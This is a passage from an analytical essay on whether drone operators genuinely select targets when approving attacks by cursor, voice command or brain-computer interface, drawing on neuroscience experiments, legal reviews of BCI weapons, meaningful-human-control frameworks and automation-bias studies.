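Gubrud and Altmann's case is harder when the single candidate is a group. For example, six trucks might be driving along a road, with nothing else in view, when the operator says "Go". As with a click on a group symbol, the operator has chosen the group only if they already knew which trucks belonged to it, because the word "Go" doesn't identify them.

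Suppose instead that a second column comes out from behind some trees two seconds after the operator speaks. The operator can only have meant the first, so the software should apply "Go" to what was on the operator's screen when the operator began to speak, as with a delayed click. If the software looks for "the group in view" only when the drone is ready to attack, it finds two groups and has to select one itself, and the operator has only given permission.

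Taking the word to mean the first column settles which target the operator meant, but the operator's permission may no longer hold. The second column could be a line of buses, and an operator who had seen them might have waited. A pilot would probably report the new vehicles and ask again. Software could likewise cancel the order and ask again whenever something new appeared near the target, but on a busy road it might cancel almost every order.

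"Engage the trucks" is also ambiguous between particular targets and a category. It can mean the three trucks the operator is looking at, or any trucks the drone finds. A cautious system would make a numbered list of the three trucks and ask the operator to confirm it. A fourth truck that drove up a minute later would not be on the list. If the system instead stored "truck" as a search term, the drone could attack the fourth truck too, and the operator would have chosen only its category.

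The logs could show a spoken approval when the operator gave no order. For example, the operator might ask a colleague "When do we go?", or refuse by saying "No", which the software transcribes as "Go".

Such errors may be rare for one operator and still common across a force. Suppose the software mistakes other speech for "Go" once every 100 hours of listening. Fifty consoles listening around the clock would total 1,200 hours a day and produce 12 false orders. A button the operator must hold while speaking would reduce the listening time to a few seconds per attack, but it would occupy a hand again.

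Choosing a rarer word would help too. In 1977, 583 people died when two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, after one crew began its take-off run without clearance during a confused radio exchange. Controllers now say "take-off" only when giving or cancelling take-off clearance, and say "departure" at other times. "Go" would be a poor choice by that standard, since operators often say it for other reasons.

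### What speech can add to a click

Speech leaves the hands and eyes free, which matters most to someone who is also flying an aircraft, driving or taking cover. Unlike a cursor, it also lets an operator describe the target and give a reason for choosing it, as in "the launcher under the trees, the one that just fired". The operator can also add a condition, such as "only if the road is clear". Others can later compare these words with what the sensors recorded.

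A description also lets the system check for operator error. If the cursor is on a green lorry and the operator says "white truck", the operator has either mispointed or misspoken, and the software can ask for clarification before acting. Using voice and cursor together is therefore better than using either alone. According to Strachan, the US Naval Research Laboratory has been exploring ways to combine natural language with gesture, touch and visual displays.

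Speech is convenient because an operator can say "Go" while looking at something else, but this is also the main objection to it. Putting a cursor on a truck requires looking at the screen. Puscas cites an international standard that defines a user interface as the components that provide both information and controls. A microphone provides only control, so the operator has to learn about the target through some other part of the interface. Speaking also seems to give people a weaker sense of having caused a result than pressing a button does.

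Designers could require the operator to state a description and a reason before every attack, which would force them to pay some attention to the image. This would work best if the software rejected descriptions that did not match the object, and if the operator had to compose the words instead of reading them from the screen. Even then, an operator who says "launcher, road clear" forty times a day may keep saying it after they have stopped looking at the road.

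## A decision read from brain signals

Gubrud and Altmann's third operator makes a conscious decision that a brain-computer interface (BCI) detects and passes to the weapon. Whether that amounts to selecting a target depends partly on what the BCI has detected. Recognising a launcher, deciding to attack it and imagining a button press are different mental acts, and current devices detect some much better than others.

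### From brain activity to a command

A BCI turns brain activity into a command in four steps:

1. **Recording.** Electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity. A cap that records from the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), is safe and easy to remove, but its signal is weak and muscle activity interferes with it. Electrodes in the brain record more precisely but require surgery.
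2. **Decoding.** Software compares the recording with patterns it learned from earlier sessions, in which the user imagined, say, moving the right hand many times. It produces a score for how well the new activity matches.
3. **Threshold.** The system compares the score with a minimum value.
4. **Command.** If the score is high enough, the computer sends the instruction, such as "turn left" or "fire".

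The threshold matters because brain signals vary, even when the same person imagines the same movement twice. A low threshold lets the system detect faint commands but also causes it to mistake other brain activity for commands, while a high one causes it to miss more real commands. Someone has to weigh these errors and set the threshold before the attack, so whether the weapon fires depends partly on a number the operator may never have seen.

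*Rethinking Brain–Computer Interfaces for Soft Robotic Systems* describes the three kinds of BCI that engineers distinguish. An active BCI responds to a deliberate mental act, such as imagining a hand movement. A reactive BCI picks up the brain's response to something the user sees or hears. A passive BCI only monitors the user's state, for example to detect fatigue.

### Two ways to fire the same gun

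In *Merging man and machine*, Denise Koecke (2025) applies the first two kinds to one weapon, an unmanned ground vehicle with a machine gun and a camera that can look in every direction.

In her Mode A, which uses an active BCI, the operator looks around through the camera, identifies a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the imagined movement and the gun fires.

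In Mode B, which uses a reactive BCI, the system shows the operator a new picture of the vehicle's surroundings every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The operator looks for lawful targets. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, the operator's brain responds, which triggers the gun. According to Koecke, this happens before the operator is aware of having seen the target. The operator can disconnect at any time but does not decide on individual shots.

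Mode B also has a timing problem similar to that of a delayed click. If a new picture appears every 200 milliseconds, the response to the first arrives while the second or third is on the screen. The system has to work out which picture caused the response, and an error of one picture could mean attacking the wrong object.

Mode A requires the operator to make a conscious decision and also imagine a movement, whereas in Mode B the gun fires before the operator has consciously decided anything.

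### What the brain's response to an image shows

Reactive BCIs often use a brain wave called the P300, named for its delay of about 300 milliseconds. *Physiological and Medico-Social Research Trends of the Wave P300* divides it into two parts. The earlier one peaks after 250 to 280 milliseconds and accompanies shifts of attention and the processing of something new. The later one is the classic P300.

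The wave appears when a person pays special attention to something. *Is Neural Activity Detected by ERP-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Task Specific?* describes a typical experiment, in which people watch a series of items, silently count the ones they are looking for and ignore the rest. The counted items produce a larger wave. The larger wave therefore shows that an item is relevant to the person's task. It would presumably also appear if the task were to find ambulances in order to protect them.

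Neuroscientists disagree about whether the P300 comes before awareness or is a sign of it. Either way, Mode B bypasses the operator's decision, because the gun fires as soon as the wave appears. Koecke also describes the brain's reaction as faster than any computer's, which is doubtful now that image-recognition software can process dozens of video frames a second. If the brain still has an advantage, it is more likely to be in noticing things the software has not learned to recognise.

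The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested this ability in the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, or CT2WS. HRL Laboratories' *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011) describes a 120-megapixel camera with a 120-degree field of view. Software picked out possible targets and showed them to an operator, and an EEG cap recorded when the operator detected a threat. MIT Technology Review reported that participants reviewed footage from military test sites in desert and rain forest, looking for things like people on foot and approaching vehicles.

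DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors* (2012) reports that the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. With a person wearing the cap, the number fell to five, out of 2,304 "target events" an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. MIT Technology Review reported the same improvement as a fall from 35% to 0.2%. These percentages match the false alarms divided by all 2,304 events, not by the number of alarms. In an hour with ten real threats, the system would catch about nine and raise five false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms would be false.

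That is still an impressive result for a warning device, because a soldier who gets a false alarm can look again. In Mode B, a false alarm would fire the gun before the soldier could do so.

The task in CT2WS was also easier than selecting a lawful target. A person on foot in an empty desert is worth a warning whether or not they are a combatant. Koecke cites a 2017 study by Marathe and colleagues in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare those without. Median error rates ranged from 5% to 12%, depending on the set-up. Even a perfect score would not have been enough for a real attack, since a man with a rifle may be a civilian, such as a farmer protecting his goats.

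### Ten targets in a thousand images

False alarms are a particular problem when targets are rare. Suppose an operator sees 1,000 images, 10 of which show targets. If the decoder flags 90% of the targets and 5% of the other images, it flags 9 images with targets and about 50 without.

- Of the 10 targets, it catches 9.
- Of the 990 other images, it fires on 49.5, or about 50.
- It therefore produces about 59 signals, of which 9, or roughly 15%, concern real targets.

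The general formula is

share of signals that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of images that show targets, h is the decoder's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. With p = 0.01, h = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the result is 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.15.

With these error rates, about 85% of the "decisions" the decoder reports are false. If each image lasts 200 milliseconds, the whole series takes 200 seconds, and the weapon would fire at something harmless about once every four seconds. For 95% of the reported decisions to be real at the same hit rate, the decoder could report a decision for only about one harmless image in 2,100.

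Showing the operator a higher proportion of targets would make the signals more reliable, but only up to a point. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* explains that the P300 appears when targets are rare enough, at around 10% of the images. At that rate, 1,000 images would produce 90 true signals and 45 false ones, so a third of the signals would still be wrong.

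The system could also show each flagged image a second time and fire only if the operator's brain responded again. If the errors were independent, about 8 of the 9 true signals and 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones would pass the second check, so roughly three quarters of the remaining signals would be true. But some errors would repeat, because an operator who mistakes a muckrake for a rifle at a quick glance may well do so again at the next one.

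These numbers are acceptable for sorting satellite photographs, because an analyst who examines 59 images instead of 1,000 saves a lot of time and can discard the 50 mistakes.

### When a decision to act begins

An active BCI avoids acting on recognition alone, but it might still act on brain activity that precedes the user's conscious decision. This worry goes back to experiments by the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet in the 1980s. Participants watched a pointer go round a clock face and moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the pointer had been when they became aware of intending to move. Libet also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. According to *Decoding time from space*, the readiness potential tended to begin 300 milliseconds or more before the reported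 intention.

Many people concluded that the brain decides first and that the conscious decision comes too late to matter, though critics have disputed this interpretation on several grounds. If it is correct, a BCI that read the readiness potential would detect the operator's decision before the operator was aware of it.

*The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move when they agreed to take part, and that only their awareness of the exact moment lagged behind. Likewise, an operator who has spent ten minutes deciding to attack a launcher has made the important decision long before the final second.

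Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned the readiness potential itself. Researchers find it by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging what came before. Schurger's model assumes that brain activity drifts up and down at random. In the model, a person with no reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when this activity crosses a threshold. Averaging backwards from those crossings produces a smooth build-up, although the person had decided nothing when it began.

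If that model is right, the readiness potential should be missing when people choose for reasons. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people who chose between pairs of charities. In deliberate trials, the chosen charity would receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each charity would get $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds over deliberate choices and 1.0 second over arbitrary ones. The readiness potential appeared clearly before arbitrary key presses but was absent on average before deliberate ones, although 5 of the 18 participants showed a significant build-up before those too. A weapon that fired on the readiness potential would therefore be worst at detecting the kind of decision the law of war requires.

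The early part of the readiness potential does not seem to mark the start of a conscious intention either. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, they had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. Among the 20 students included in this analysis, the build-up before the tone was unrelated to the answer. The build-up appeared only when the tone came so late that the student pressed the bar anyway. When the researchers counted those trials as "preparing", they found the same link that an earlier study had reported.

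All of these experiments involved small movements in a laboratory, and only Maoz and colleagues gave people something to lose by choosing badly. The experiments don't show when an operator decides to attack, but they make it hard to treat an early brain signal as the real decision and the operator's conscious thoughts as an afterthought.

### How late a person can change their mind

A person can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. Blankertz and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describe an experiment by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which ten people played against a computer. Each participant won a point for pressing a floor button with a foot while a light was green, and lost a point for pressing it after the light had turned red.

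In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used EEG recordings from this stage to train a BCI to predict the participants' movements. In the next two stages, the BCI turned the light red whenever it predicted a movement. Participants pressed successfully on about two thirds of trials in the first stage, but on only about a third once the BCI was predicting their movements. Sensors on the calf muscle showed exactly when each movement began.

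If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, participants could almost always cancel without moving. After that point, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before the foot reached the button. The readiness potential had begun more than a second before the movement, so for about 800 milliseconds the brain was already preparing an action that the person could still cancel. The boundary varies from trial to trial, and *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* cites another estimate, by Matsuhashi and Hallett, of about 130 milliseconds.

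Blankertz and colleagues conclude that no critical action should be triggered in this way, because the gain in speed removes the chance to reconsider. An operator about to press a fire button could see a bus come round the corner half a second before the finger would have moved, and stop. If a BCI had already fired the weapon on detecting the brain's preparation to move, stopping the finger would make no difference.

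Such a device could still be useful for actions that are easy to undo. Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, suggested on the Red Cross's law and policy blog in August 2025 that a BCI might detect a soldier's intention to manoeuvre and start an evasive movement sooner. If the soldier was about to change their mind, the vehicle would swerve unnecessarily, which is normally much less serious than needlessly shooting someone.

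### Cursors, inner speech and stray thoughts

Active BCIs have improved mainly through medical research. People with paralysis of all four limbs have used implants to move a computer cursor. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes decoding intended finger movements so that a person with paralysis could fly a simulated drone. With an implant of this kind, Gubrud and Altmann's third operator could move a cursor over one of eight vehicles and choose it, as their first operator does. The questions about boxes, snapping and delay would be the same as with a mouse.

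A BCI might also read words that the operator only imagines saying. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from implants in four people whose speech was unintelligible or gone. Three of them imagined saying sentences made from a list of 50 words, and the system turned these into text in real time, with word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rates for two participants were between 26% and 54%. Even at 14%, an eight-word order would contain about one mistake on average.

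The researchers also tested whether such a device might pick up thoughts the user did not mean to send. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody had told her to put the arrows into words, but a decoder could distinguish the directions using signals from her speech area. The effect disappeared with a single arrow, which she had no need to rehearse. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the system decoded tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought freely, however, most of the output was gibberish, and the system could not reconstruct a train of thought.

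One stray word would be enough to give a weapon a false order. A system that detected a silent "go" would probably produce more false orders than one that detected a spoken "go", because people presumably think the word far more often than they say it.

Kunz and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first was to train the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. Imagined and attempted words produced similar patterns in the motor cortex, but the patterns also differed depending on whether the person was trying to speak. The decoder could use this difference to ignore imagined words, at least in tests on recordings. The second remedy was a keyword that the user had to think before the system would decode anything else. In live tests with one participant, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she had used the keyword.

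A decoder can distinguish a real attempt to act from idle imagination, which makes an attempt a much better command. But when an able-bodied military operator attempts to press a button, they press it, so the BCI is unnecessary. Koecke's Mode A therefore relies on imagined movement, which the operator might also produce while rehearsing an attack or wondering whether to make one.

### When software infers the user's goal

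Because brain signals are noisy, researchers increasingly add software that guesses what the user is trying to do. Lee and colleagues (2025) combined an EEG cap with what they call an AI copilot. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot more than doubled the rate at which healthy participants reached targets with a cursor and raised it 3.9-fold for a participant with paralysis. That participant also used a robotic arm to pick up and move blocks, succeeding 93% of the time with the copilot but unable to complete the task without it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the copilot as helping to infer the user's intent.

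For someone who wants to move a block, this is simply a better tool. For an operator who is supposed to select the target, it could hand part of the selection to the software. A simplified calculation, which is not how Lee's system works, shows how. The screen shows a launcher and a lorry. From its knowledge of past attacks, the copilot considers the launcher nine times as likely to be what the operator wants. The operator has noticed that the launcher is a wooden decoy and wants the lorry, and the brain signal favours the lorry by three to one. Combining the two, the copilot multiplies the odds:

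9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1

The copilot calculates a 75% probability that the operator wants the launcher. The brain signal correctly indicated a different target, but the software's expectation outweighed it. When the operator does want the launcher, the copilot will report success even if the brain signal contributed almost nothing.

The effect depends on how much the designers leave to the software. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues built a system for household robots with three settings: assisted steering, shared autonomy and full automation (*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 2026). In a weapon with these settings, an operator using assisted steering could guide a cursor to one vehicle. Under full automation, the operator might only express a goal, such as "stop the convoy", and the software would work out which vehicle to hit. Both would count as brain control. Moreno and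 colleagues report that DARPA's biological technology office has described its ultimate aim as "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI system share control of a task (*The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, 2022).

### Is a conscious decision enough?

The case for accepting the third operator's decision as a selection is simple:

1. Selecting a target is a mental act, that of making up one's mind to attack this object.
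2. The BCI detects this act and reports it to the weapon.
3. Nothing else is needed for selection, so the operator has selected the target.

There is a case for counting a decision read from brain signals as selecting a target. A mouse click adds no judgement to the decision behind it, and a paralysed officer who gave orders by blinking could clearly select a target. The Pentagon's definition of selection as a "determination" also seems to allow selection by brain signal. If moving a muscle does not improve the choice, it is not obvious why a rule should require it.

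The claim that selection is a mental act is reasonable, but recognising a launcher and deciding to attack it are different mental acts. Recognition happens to the operator, as when one recognises a friend's face in a crowd. Deciding to attack involves treating "leave it alone" as a real possibility. An operator can recognise twenty launchers in an afternoon and decide not to attack any of them. This claim therefore does not support Mode B, even if its decoder never makes an error.

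Researchers have no agreed definition of a voluntary act, but *Action fluency and conscious intention* cites one based on four features: the person is conscious of the action, it is spontaneous or new, it has no immediate external trigger, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. An imagined button press fits this definition much better than an evoked response, which the image triggers directly and the person need not be conscious of.

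Even a conscious decision is not yet a command. An operator may have firmly decided to attack the launcher as soon as the bus has driven past. A perfect mind-reading device would report that decision correctly, but acting on it now would kill the people on the bus. Commanding an attack means doing something in order to set it off at that moment. With a button, the operator does this by moving a finger. An active BCI needs a substitute for that movement, and an imagined press can serve if the operator imagines it only for that purpose. A silent decision cannot, because people constantly make and revise decisions without meaning anything to happen yet. Gubrud and Altmann's example, taken literally, omits the act of commanding the attack.

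The claim that the device reports the operator's mental act is the weakest of all, because a decoder only estimates that act. A record that the BCI sent "fire" shows only that a score passed a threshold. If a command and no command are equally likely, a decoder with the error rates from the 1,000 images conveys about 0.62 bits of information about which it was, compared with 1 bit for a perfectly reliable button. Gielas makes the same point about investigations. The decoder adds a further layer between the person and the weapon, so after a wrongful killing it is harder to tell whether the operator intended the shot, the device malfunctioned or the algorithm misread an ambiguous signal.

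A conscious decision can be enough to settle which target the operator wants. Before the target can be attacked, the operator must also give a command, and the system must be reliable enough for others to treat its output as the operator's.

### The legal review of both modes

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon or means of warfare would be unlawful to use. Koecke applies this review to both modes. She first argues that it must include the operator, who remains a combatant but also becomes part of the weapon system. Unlike a rifle, which anyone who captures it can fire, the armed vehicle cannot fire without the brain it is connected to. Reviewers must therefore also examine how that brain gives the command.

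Koecke concludes that Mode A, an active BCI, is lawful. The operator can hesitate, reflect and look around before imagining the press, and so can distinguish combatants from civilians as well as any soldier can. Judging proportionality is no harder than with other remotely controlled weapons.

She objects to Mode B because the operator cannot predict or veto the moment the command goes out. The legal scholar Gregor Noll goes further, arguing that proportionality requires an inner dialogue in words, which a subconscious response can never be. She replies that soldiers under fire do not reason like that either, and that a person might even make a proportionate judgement subconsciously, but could not guide the result or stop it.

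Koecke then considers whether testing could make up for this. In a simulation, the operator would respond subconsciously to a series of scenes and later judge the same scenes at leisure. If the two sets of answers nearly always agreed, one could argue that the quick responses were reliable enough. She rejects this argument because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians continues after testing ends, and because letting the same person decide consciously is an obvious precaution that is available.

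The main argument for skipping that precaution is speed. Koecke answers that if reactive BCIs are unlawful, neither side may use them, so neither falls behind. Koecke also argues that an army cannot justify a weapon by the pace of fighting if the weapon itself creates that pace. The first answer is not very convincing, because an enemy may break the law or use an autonomous weapon that is faster than any human brain. The second is better, but it only applies to the army that speeds up the fighting first.

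Koecke finishes the review with three requirements for human control that the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik drew from the literature. The operator must understand the situation and the weapon, be able to choose whether to use it, and keep control during the operation. Mode B meets the first two, because an operator can learn when their quick responses are accurate and can leave the system off when they aren't. It meets part of the third, since the operator can limit how many targets the gun may attack, but they can't cancel a shot that the system fires before they know about it. Koecke therefore finds reactive BCIs unlawful from the outset.

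Her conclusion is sound for the system she describes, but it depends on the response being directly connected to the trigger. If the same response only put a box around the object and the operator then made the choice, the system would be a version of CT2WS, and her objection would not apply. She acknowledges that her two modes are simplified and that researchers are building hybrids. She also accepts that one could apply the duty of precaution only to particular attacks. On that view, a state could acquire a reactive BCI but would have to take constant care when using it.

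Her approval of Mode A also has a weak point, because it rests on an operator who looks through a camera and decides alone. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, consider future devices that also send information from an AI system into the brain. Such a device might alert a soldier to something their eyes had registered but they had not noticed, much as a comrade might shout "enemy to your left". The soldier would turn and fire. A human would technically be in the loop, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb worry that the soldier might only be executing the AI's commands. Because the device is meant to speed up reactions, they think it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question it. Soldiers might not even be able to tell the machine's input from their own thoughts, which would complicate their criminal liability.

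In that situation, the operator could consciously imagine pressing the button and still have contributed very little to the choice. Automation bias can have the same effect on someone looking at a screen, but that person can at least see that a label is a label. Lubell and Al-Khateeb therefore want weapons reviews to examine how a BCI affects the soldier's actions as well as how accurately it detects threats. The devices they discuss are largely hypothetical, and they call for research into whether people could recognise which information came from the AI.

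### An imagined press with a separate confirmation

The best defense of the BCI is that a well-designed active one could match a button. The operator would guide a cursor to the launcher by imagining hand movements. The system would then freeze a close-up of the launcher on the screen and wait for a second, quite different mental command. This would separate choosing the target from ordering the attack, give the operator time to notice a decoding error, and prevent a passing thought alone from starting an attack.

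Whether it would match a button depends on how often both signals occur by accident. Suppose other brain activity sets off the first signal six times an hour, with a 1% chance of an accidental confirmation each time. That makes 0.06 false orders an hour, or about one every 17 hours. Fifty consoles running around the clock would produce 72 a day, six times as many as in the earlier example of software that mishears "Go". A real system might do much better, but its makers would have to show this with many hours of recordings from operators who were tired, frightened or thinking about something else. The two errors might also be related, for instance if a sudden fright disturbed the whole recording.

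Confirming with a physical switch would remove most of these errors, but an operator with a free hand would then have little reason to use the BCI. Koecke notes that even without a confirmation step, Mode A can speed up an attack only to some extent, because the operator still has to make a conscious effort. The case for brain control is therefore strongest for an operator who cannot use their hands. That operator would need a hands-free way to confirm, such as holding their gaze on a marked part of the screen.

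Stopping the weapon raises the same difficulty. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina, 2019) argues that users must have an unconditional ability to override a military brain-machine interface, and that the interface must have a built-in fail-safe. If the override is itself a mental command, it goes through the same electrodes and decoder as the order to fire. A loose electrode or a badly trained decoder could then start an attack and keep the operator from stopping it. A separate switch, or a rule that the weapon holds fire whenever the signal becomes unclear, would avoid this.

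## What the operator must know, and the time and freedom to refuse

A separate stop switch helps only if the operator knows when to press it, has time to reach it and can press it without fear of punishment. The same three conditions apply to the command to fire. A cursor movement, a spoken "Go" or an imagined button press can convey a decision to attack only if the operator has already made one, so none of these signals is enough by itself to show that a human selected the target.

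Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, put this claim to the diplomats in Geneva. They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. And a person who simply presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From there they derived four elements of control:

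- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and where it will operate.
- A human acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People answer for what happens, to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes leave open how much of each is enough, which they regard as partly a political choice. Their third element allows another system to intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore meet the intervention requirement without giving the operator time to think, so the operator must have that time before the attack starts.

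In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in how long before an attack a person makes the decision. A commander who decides the day before has hours to think but must guess what will be on the road. An operator who decides during the attack can see the road but may have only seconds. They recommend making decisions early where possible and leaving room for late corrections. They add that if a design gives the operator too little time or information, the operator was never in control and becomes a scapegoat for the design.

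Knowledge and time are of little use to an operator who can't refuse. The interface can remove that freedom by continuing the attack whatever the operator decides. Orders can remove it by requiring approval of every match above a certain confidence level. A commander who keeps asking why approvals are so slow can remove much of it without giving an order.

### The same click by two operators

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018:

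- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. "System" here includes the people and their organisation as well as the machine.
- **Tracing.** One can trace the outcome back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

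Suppose two operators sit at identical consoles, and each sees a vehicle in a box labelled "launcher". The first has watched the road for 15 minutes, seen the vehicle fire a rocket and looked for buses, and knows that the software sometimes confuses launchers with lorries carrying pipes. The second came on shift a minute ago and has looked only at the box. Both click on the same pixel after the same delay. In both cases the vehicle is a launcher, and the missile hits it.

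Applying the tracking condition means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. If the vehicle had been a lorry carrying pipes, the first operator would have had a good chance of noticing, while the second would have clicked anyway. If a bus had pulled up, the first would have waited. The first attack therefore depended on the reasons for and against it, while the second depended only on the label. The same test distinguishes the careful approver from the person who presses a button when a light comes on, although both scored zero on Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility.

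The first operator also satisfies the tracing condition. The second does not, but someone else might, such as a commander who knew exactly how the software fails and still put an unprepared person at the console. If the software is also good enough never to box a lorry or ignore a bus, the system as a whole responds to the right reasons without any help from the operator. An attack can then meet both conditions even if the person who clicked understood nothing.

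The two conditions therefore work better as a test of whether an organisation controls its weapon than of whether a particular operator selected the target. An operator selects the target only if the attack depends on the operator's own reasons and the operator personally understands the system.

### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Participants playing drone operators saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times,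 after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinion was random. It introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs.

| | University sample, 135 people | Online sample, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about the missile when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
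| Final answer was right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than a coin toss. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65.1% of the answers the machine disagreed with when it showed its own answer only in a text box, and 67.9% when it was an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. A label on a weapon's display might therefore persuade an operator almost as well as a humanoid robot would.

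At this point, the participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted, but it no longer carried the symbol, so they learned nothing new by looking longer. Extra time helps only if there is something to check, so an operator with ten minutes to examine a vehicle two pixels wide is in much the same position.

The participants were also not obviously foolish. On average they were only a little over 50% confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is better should change their mind when it disagrees. Their mistake was trusting the robot's ability, and they had little way to discover this because they got no feedback on their answers. Holbrook and colleagues point out that frequent disagreement could have made the participants suspicious, but it didn't. So an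 operator needs to know both what is on the screen and how often the software is wrong about this kind of target.

### From nine countries to West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

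Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This rate looks much lower than in Holbrook's experiments, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Harder rounds raised it by about three percentage points. Those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

The researchers estimated that people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time after advice from an AI, while those who knew a little more switched 25% of the time and those who knew the most switched 16% of the time. A short introduction to the software could therefore make an operator trust it more than no introduction would.

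Horowitz and Kahn assumed that ordinary people would perform this task much as low-ranking military personnel would. To check this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could verify the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

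Cadets also switched more often after advice from a well-tested adviser (8.5% of the time) than from one still in testing (4.6%). The young members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison is doubtful because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. If it does include them all, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer was counted as rejecting good advice.

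Training may not be why the cadets did better. They were also more accurate in practice, with 77% right against 52% for the public, which is hardly more than guessing. The statistical model adjusted for this, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the cause.

### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. It can show that a persuasive machine can lead an uncertain person to defer even without rank, fatigue or an enemy, but not how often a trained crew would do so.

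The real rate could be lower, since crews know their equipment, talk to each other and get better pictures. It could also be higher, because people in both sets of experiments committed to an answer before they received advice, while a drone operator often sees the software's box first. Reliable software may also raise the rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A volunteer who sees a dozen images doesn't have time to come to rely on the software in this way, but a crew may work with the same software for months.

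Explanations from the software can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, according to research that Kahn and colleagues summarise. The most effective designs in that research make people verify the output for themselves.

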